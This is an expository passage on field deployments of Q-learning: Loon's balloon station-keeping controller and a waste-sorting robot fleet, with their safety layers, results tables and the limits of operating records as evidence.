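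*Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020), a company account by Loon's chief technology officer, describes the flight tests. In July 2019, the learned controller steered one balloon over Peru while StationSeeker steered another nearby. The learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target throughout, and neither balloon needed human intervention. This is weak evidence of a general advantage, since two balloons a short distance apart can meet different winds.

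The next test lasted 39 days over the equatorial Pacific. A revised network steered a group of balloons for a total of nearly 3,000 flight hours, an average of about three balloons in the air at a time. Candido reports that it kept balloons within range more often than StationSeeker and used less power. StationSeeker tended to rush towards the target, fly past it and turn back. The learned controller moved balloons more slowly and let them drift as long as they stayed within range. Its path over Peru had also been smoother than StationSeeker's, although learned controllers often produce jerky motion.

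Loon chose the Pacific site because StationSeeker was known to perform superbly there, which made it a strong baseline. But a site that suits one controller may be easy for any controller. Osprey notes that unusual wind disturbances reached the tropics during the campaign and probably helped, and that the system might struggle to do as well elsewhere. The favourable winds do not explain why the learned controller beat StationSeeker at the same site, but they limit how far the results apply to other places, such as a station far from the equator, where there may be no wind in the right direction at any reachable altitude.

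Loon then moved the network into normal operation. Candido describes the transition as quick and smooth, with improvements "on almost every axis". The deeplearning.ai article *how to drive a balloon* reports that the network controlled the fleet over Kenya, where Loon began its first commercial service in July 2020. Loon closed in 2021 for commercial reasons.

### Why Q-learning suited the balloons

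Loon's program chose among only three actions, so it could find the highest Q-value exactly. Noise also inflated that maximum less than it would in a search over many candidates. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring of three equally good actions looks, on average, 0.85 standard deviations better than it is, compared with 2.34 for the highest-scoring of 64.

Communication delay also did little harm. Loon's navigation software ran in data centres and sent commands to the balloons by satellite, with a typical round trip of one to three minutes. That would be too long for controlling a robot arm, but a balloon in a wind of 100 km per hour drifts only 5 km in three minutes, a tenth of the distance it is allowed to stray. The network could therefore run on large computers on the ground, and each decision needed only one pass through it.

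Planning ahead was the hard part. Candido puts the number of possible decision sequences at about 3⁹⁶⁰, or 10⁴⁵⁸, far too many to search. If the 960 decisions cover two days, the length of an episode in the Balloon Learning Environment, the controller makes one every three minutes. A discount factor of 0.99 per decision would then give a planning horizon of only about five hours. A two-day horizon requires a γ of about 0.999, at which the greedy-loss bound allows a loss of up to 2,000 times the largest error in the Q-values, too large to be a useful guarantee. In practice, it probably helped that a few minutes at the wrong altitude did little harm and the next decision could reverse the mistake.

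Q-learning may not be the best method even for balloon station-keeping. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control (2025)* presents model predictive control as an underexplored alternative. This method plans with an explicit model and replans as the balloon moves. Human operators are another alternative. The balloon manufacturer Aerostar (2025) claims a record 336-day flight in which they navigated with the help of learned wind models. Loon's record was 312 days, set by a balloon that took part in the Pacific test.

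### The layers around the balloon controller

Candido says that a "safety assurance layer" surrounded the learned network. *Loon Library* (Alexander, Alvidrez and colleagues, 2021), the company's technical report on the whole project, explains that the wider system's software treated storms as temporary no-fly zones with a minimum safe altitude. Within 100 km of dangerous weather, the balloon had to stay above 60,000 feet or 5,000 feet above the highest cloud, whichever was higher. The same rules applied to hand-written and learned controllers. If the Q-network trained without these zones, it would overvalue routes through stormy regions, like the warehouse robot that kept entering the aisle where it had to drive slowly.

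A balloon that lost contact with the ground switched to simpler onboard software, which kept it at the last altitude it had been sent, prevented excess pressure and protected the battery. If contact was lost for too long (Alexander and colleagues give the example of three hours), the balloon began to descend. Flight engineers watched the fleet around the clock and could drop ballast to make a balloon climb faster when a storm formed beneath it. Loon's *1 Million Hours of Stratospheric Flight* stresses that software, not the engineers, directed the balloons' movements.

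In the Balloon Learning Environment, a balloon can fail by running out of power, flying too low, or having too much or too little pressure. The simulator's safety layer guards against each of these failures, but they can still happen in extreme conditions.

### Sorting waste in three office buildings

The waste-sorting robots had a much faster and less predictable job. People who worked in the buildings often threw rubbish into the wrong bin for recycling, compost or landfill. A robot drove to a station, found misplaced objects and moved them. *Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) reports on 24 months of development, during which 23 robots served 30 waste stations and the training data grew to 9,527 hours of robot experience.

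The method built on QT-Opt and used the same kind of search, evaluating two rounds of 128 candidate movements once a second. A movement could shift either the arm or the wheeled base, and the policy could also end the attempt. It received a reward of 1 for putting a misplaced object into the correct bin. Unlike the original QT-Opt network, this one had a memory, because the reward depended on which bin an object had come from, and the camera image no longer showed that once the object was in the gripper.

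The network also received an image in which the colour of a dot on each misplaced object indicated the correct bin. A separate vision model, trained on 30,000 labelled pictures, placed the dots, so the Q-function mainly had to learn how to pick objects up.

Three limits protected the robots and their surroundings. The search considered only arm and base positions inside fixed boxes, and it excluded poses with the gripper pointing upwards. A controller cut a movement short if any part of the robot except the fingers was about to hit something on a map built from its depth sensors. All motion stopped if the force at the wrist exceeded 7 newtons, roughly the weight of a 700-gram object. The search applied the boxes both in training and on the robot, so its backups never relied on a movement outside them.

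Most of the practice took place in "robot classrooms", where 20 robots sorted rubbish that staff had scattered on purpose. The robots recorded 540,000 attempts there in four months. The offices contributed 32,500, less than 6% of all real attempts. Training used equal shares of real and simulated attempts, so office data made up about 3% of the training data if the program sampled the real attempts evenly.

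About once a week, the engineers retrained the policy on everything recorded so far and sent the new version to the robots. They chose among saved versions with OPC, the score that Irpan and colleagues had tested on grasping networks. This is a rare example of engineers routinely using an offline test of a Q-function.

The engineers modelled crisp packets in the simulator as rigid objects, which made a flat packet almost impossible to grasp. The policy learned to end the attempt as soon as it saw one, and it did the same with real packets, even though a gripper can press down and pinch them. The Q-function had learned values that were correct only for the simulated physics, and because the robot always gave up, it never collected the data to correct them. Modelling the packets as soft objects gave the policy an incentive to attempt the grasp.

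### What real data added

Herzog and colleagues measured the effect of each part of the system on nine arrangements of waste copied from the offices, with up to 20 attempts to sort each one:

| Version | Misplaced objects sorted |
|---|---|
| Full system | 84% |
| Without memory | 70% |
| Trained only in simulation | 67% |
| Without the coloured dots | 59% |
| Trained only in simulation, from a poor starting policy | 46% |

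Adding real data raised the result from 67% to 84%, but removing the dots lowered it more than removing all the real data did. Recognising what an object is made of was evidently as much of an obstacle as moving it. The percentages for the reduced versions are consistent with tests on 46 or 92 objects, so the difference between 67% and 70% may be only one or two objects.

The researchers also trained policies with none, a quarter, half and all of the real data, and performance rose steadily. On three arrangements of objects that the robots had never handled, the largest gain came from the last step, from half the data to all of it, so the benefit had not yet levelled off. Since nearly all of this data came from the classrooms, the experiment shows the value of real practice in general but not how much the office data contributed. The offices also helped because engineers kept rebuilding common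 office scenes in the classrooms, where the robots could practise on them repeatedly.

### A lower score as the offices filled up

When the engineers set up a classroom scene at one station in each building, the robots sorted 93% of the objects, the same share as in the classroom. For waste that office workers had left, the measure was instead the share of misplaced waste, by weight, that the robots removed.

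| Period | Days | Station visits | Reduction in misplaced weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 to February 2022 | 160 | 51 | 52% |
| November 2021 to April 2022 | 165 | 15 | 53% |
| May to August 2022 | 104 | 277 | 39% |

Percentages by object count and by weight are not directly comparable. A robot that moves ten wrappers of 2 grams each and leaves one bottle of 180 grams has sorted 91% of the objects but only 10% of the weight. Still, the staged scenes were clearly easier than real bins, which overflowed, held spilled liquids, or contained boxes too large for the gripper to lift.

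The score also fell over time, even though the policy kept receiving new data. The offices were nearly empty during the pandemic, and when people came back they brought more rubbish and more kinds of it, so the office figures do not show whether retraining helped or hurt. To find out, the engineers would have had to alternate an old version of the policy with the new one at the same stations in the same weeks. Loon did something close to this when it flew StationSeeker as a comparison, so its flights are better evidence about the learned controller than the office figures are about the sorting policy.

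### Newer fleets and warehouses

*Learning While Deploying (2026)* applies learned values to a larger, general-purpose robot policy, which is first trained on recorded data and then improved while a fleet of robots works. It uses the learned values to train the policy, so it is an actor-critic method. On eight real tasks, including restocking groceries, it achieved the best overall results of the methods compared, with the clearest gains on long tasks. The developers chose the tasks and measured the results themselves, so the results are not equivalent to an operator's log of a working shop. The developers also acknowledge that the method does not explicitly model the safety of the robot's actions, so any protection has to come from outside the policy.

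Assigning storage boxes in a warehouse is more like Loon's task, with slow decisions and discrete actions. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers (2026)* uses a DQN to choose boxes and assign them to stations where people or robots work. The DQN makes one decision a minute, and a training run covers 300 simulated days. Results improved considerably with training, but they all come from a simulator that leaves out low-level physical details. They are a reason to try the method in a warehouse, but do not yet count as field use.

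### Balloons and sorting robots compared

| | Loon's balloons | Waste-sorting fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rate | About one every three minutes | One a second |
| Actions | Rise, sink, do nothing | Continuous movements of arm, gripper or base; end the attempt |
| Finding the best action | Compare three Q-values | Score 256 candidates |
| Training data | Simulated flights | Half simulated, half real |
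| Limits on actions | Storm zones, power and pressure protection | Workspace boxes, collision map, force limit |
| Fallback | Simple onboard software; the older controller could do the same job | Stop moving |
| Human role | Engineers on watch at all hours | People labelled the practice attempts and rearranged the waste |

The fallbacks differ because an arm above a waste bin can stop at any moment and be reasonably safe, while a balloon cannot stop. The arm's designers therefore did not need a second policy, but Loon had to give its balloon something sensible to do for hours without instructions.

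The balloons are the clearer example of success for a policy trained entirely in simulation. Their simulator had to model winds and battery charge roughly correctly, and the balloons made no contact with objects. The sorting robots needed real data for what simulators model badly. Neither deployment tested greedy Q-learning on a fast machine near people. The sorting robots came closest, but they made one slow decision at a time, within boundaries that kept them at the bins.

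### What an operating record can leave out

Field records can reveal changes that a short trial misses, such as the return of office workers. They also show whether the people and software around a policy can keep it running. But even a long test may be too short to rule out rare failures. If 3,000 flight hours pass without a loss, the statistical rule used for test attempts supports a claim of fewer than one loss per 1,000 hours. At one loss per 1,000 hours, a balloon would have less than one chance in 1,000 of completing a 300-day flight. The evidence would be weaker still because balloons in the same region share the same weather.

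Readers can also easily read too much into the numbers that operators choose to publish. Herzog and colleagues report 3,803 visits to waste stations, but their table of contamination results covers only 343 of them, or 9%. The headline reduction of "up to 53%" comes from a 165-day period with 15 visits, while the reduction in the period with the most visits was 39%. Loon's total of almost two million flight hours includes the years before the learned controller existed, so it is weak evidence of that controller's reliability.

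Safety filters can also hide a policy's errors. A fleet with no collisions may have a policy that never proposes a dangerous movement, or one that proposes them daily but is stopped by the force limit. The two fleets look identical until someone moves the policy to a robot with a weaker filter. An informative record would count how often a filter or a person intervened, and the hours or attempts in which they could have. The office statistics report visits and contamination but not interventions.

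The incidents that operators do publish may be unrelated to Q-values. Alexander and colleagues report that Loon made two communications payloads unusable, out of hundreds flown, while setting up and running the service, and they discuss the losses as a drawback of frequent software updates. The flight computers kept working, both balloons landed normally, and nothing in the account suggests that the steering policy caused the losses.

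To attribute an incident to a Q-function, investigators would need the input the network received, the Q-values it produced, the action it chose and the action the machine carried out. They would also have to show that another available action would have done better, and rule out other causes such as a late image or a broken sensor. For instance, a balloon may drift out of range despite accurate Q-values if every wind it can reach is blowing the wrong way.
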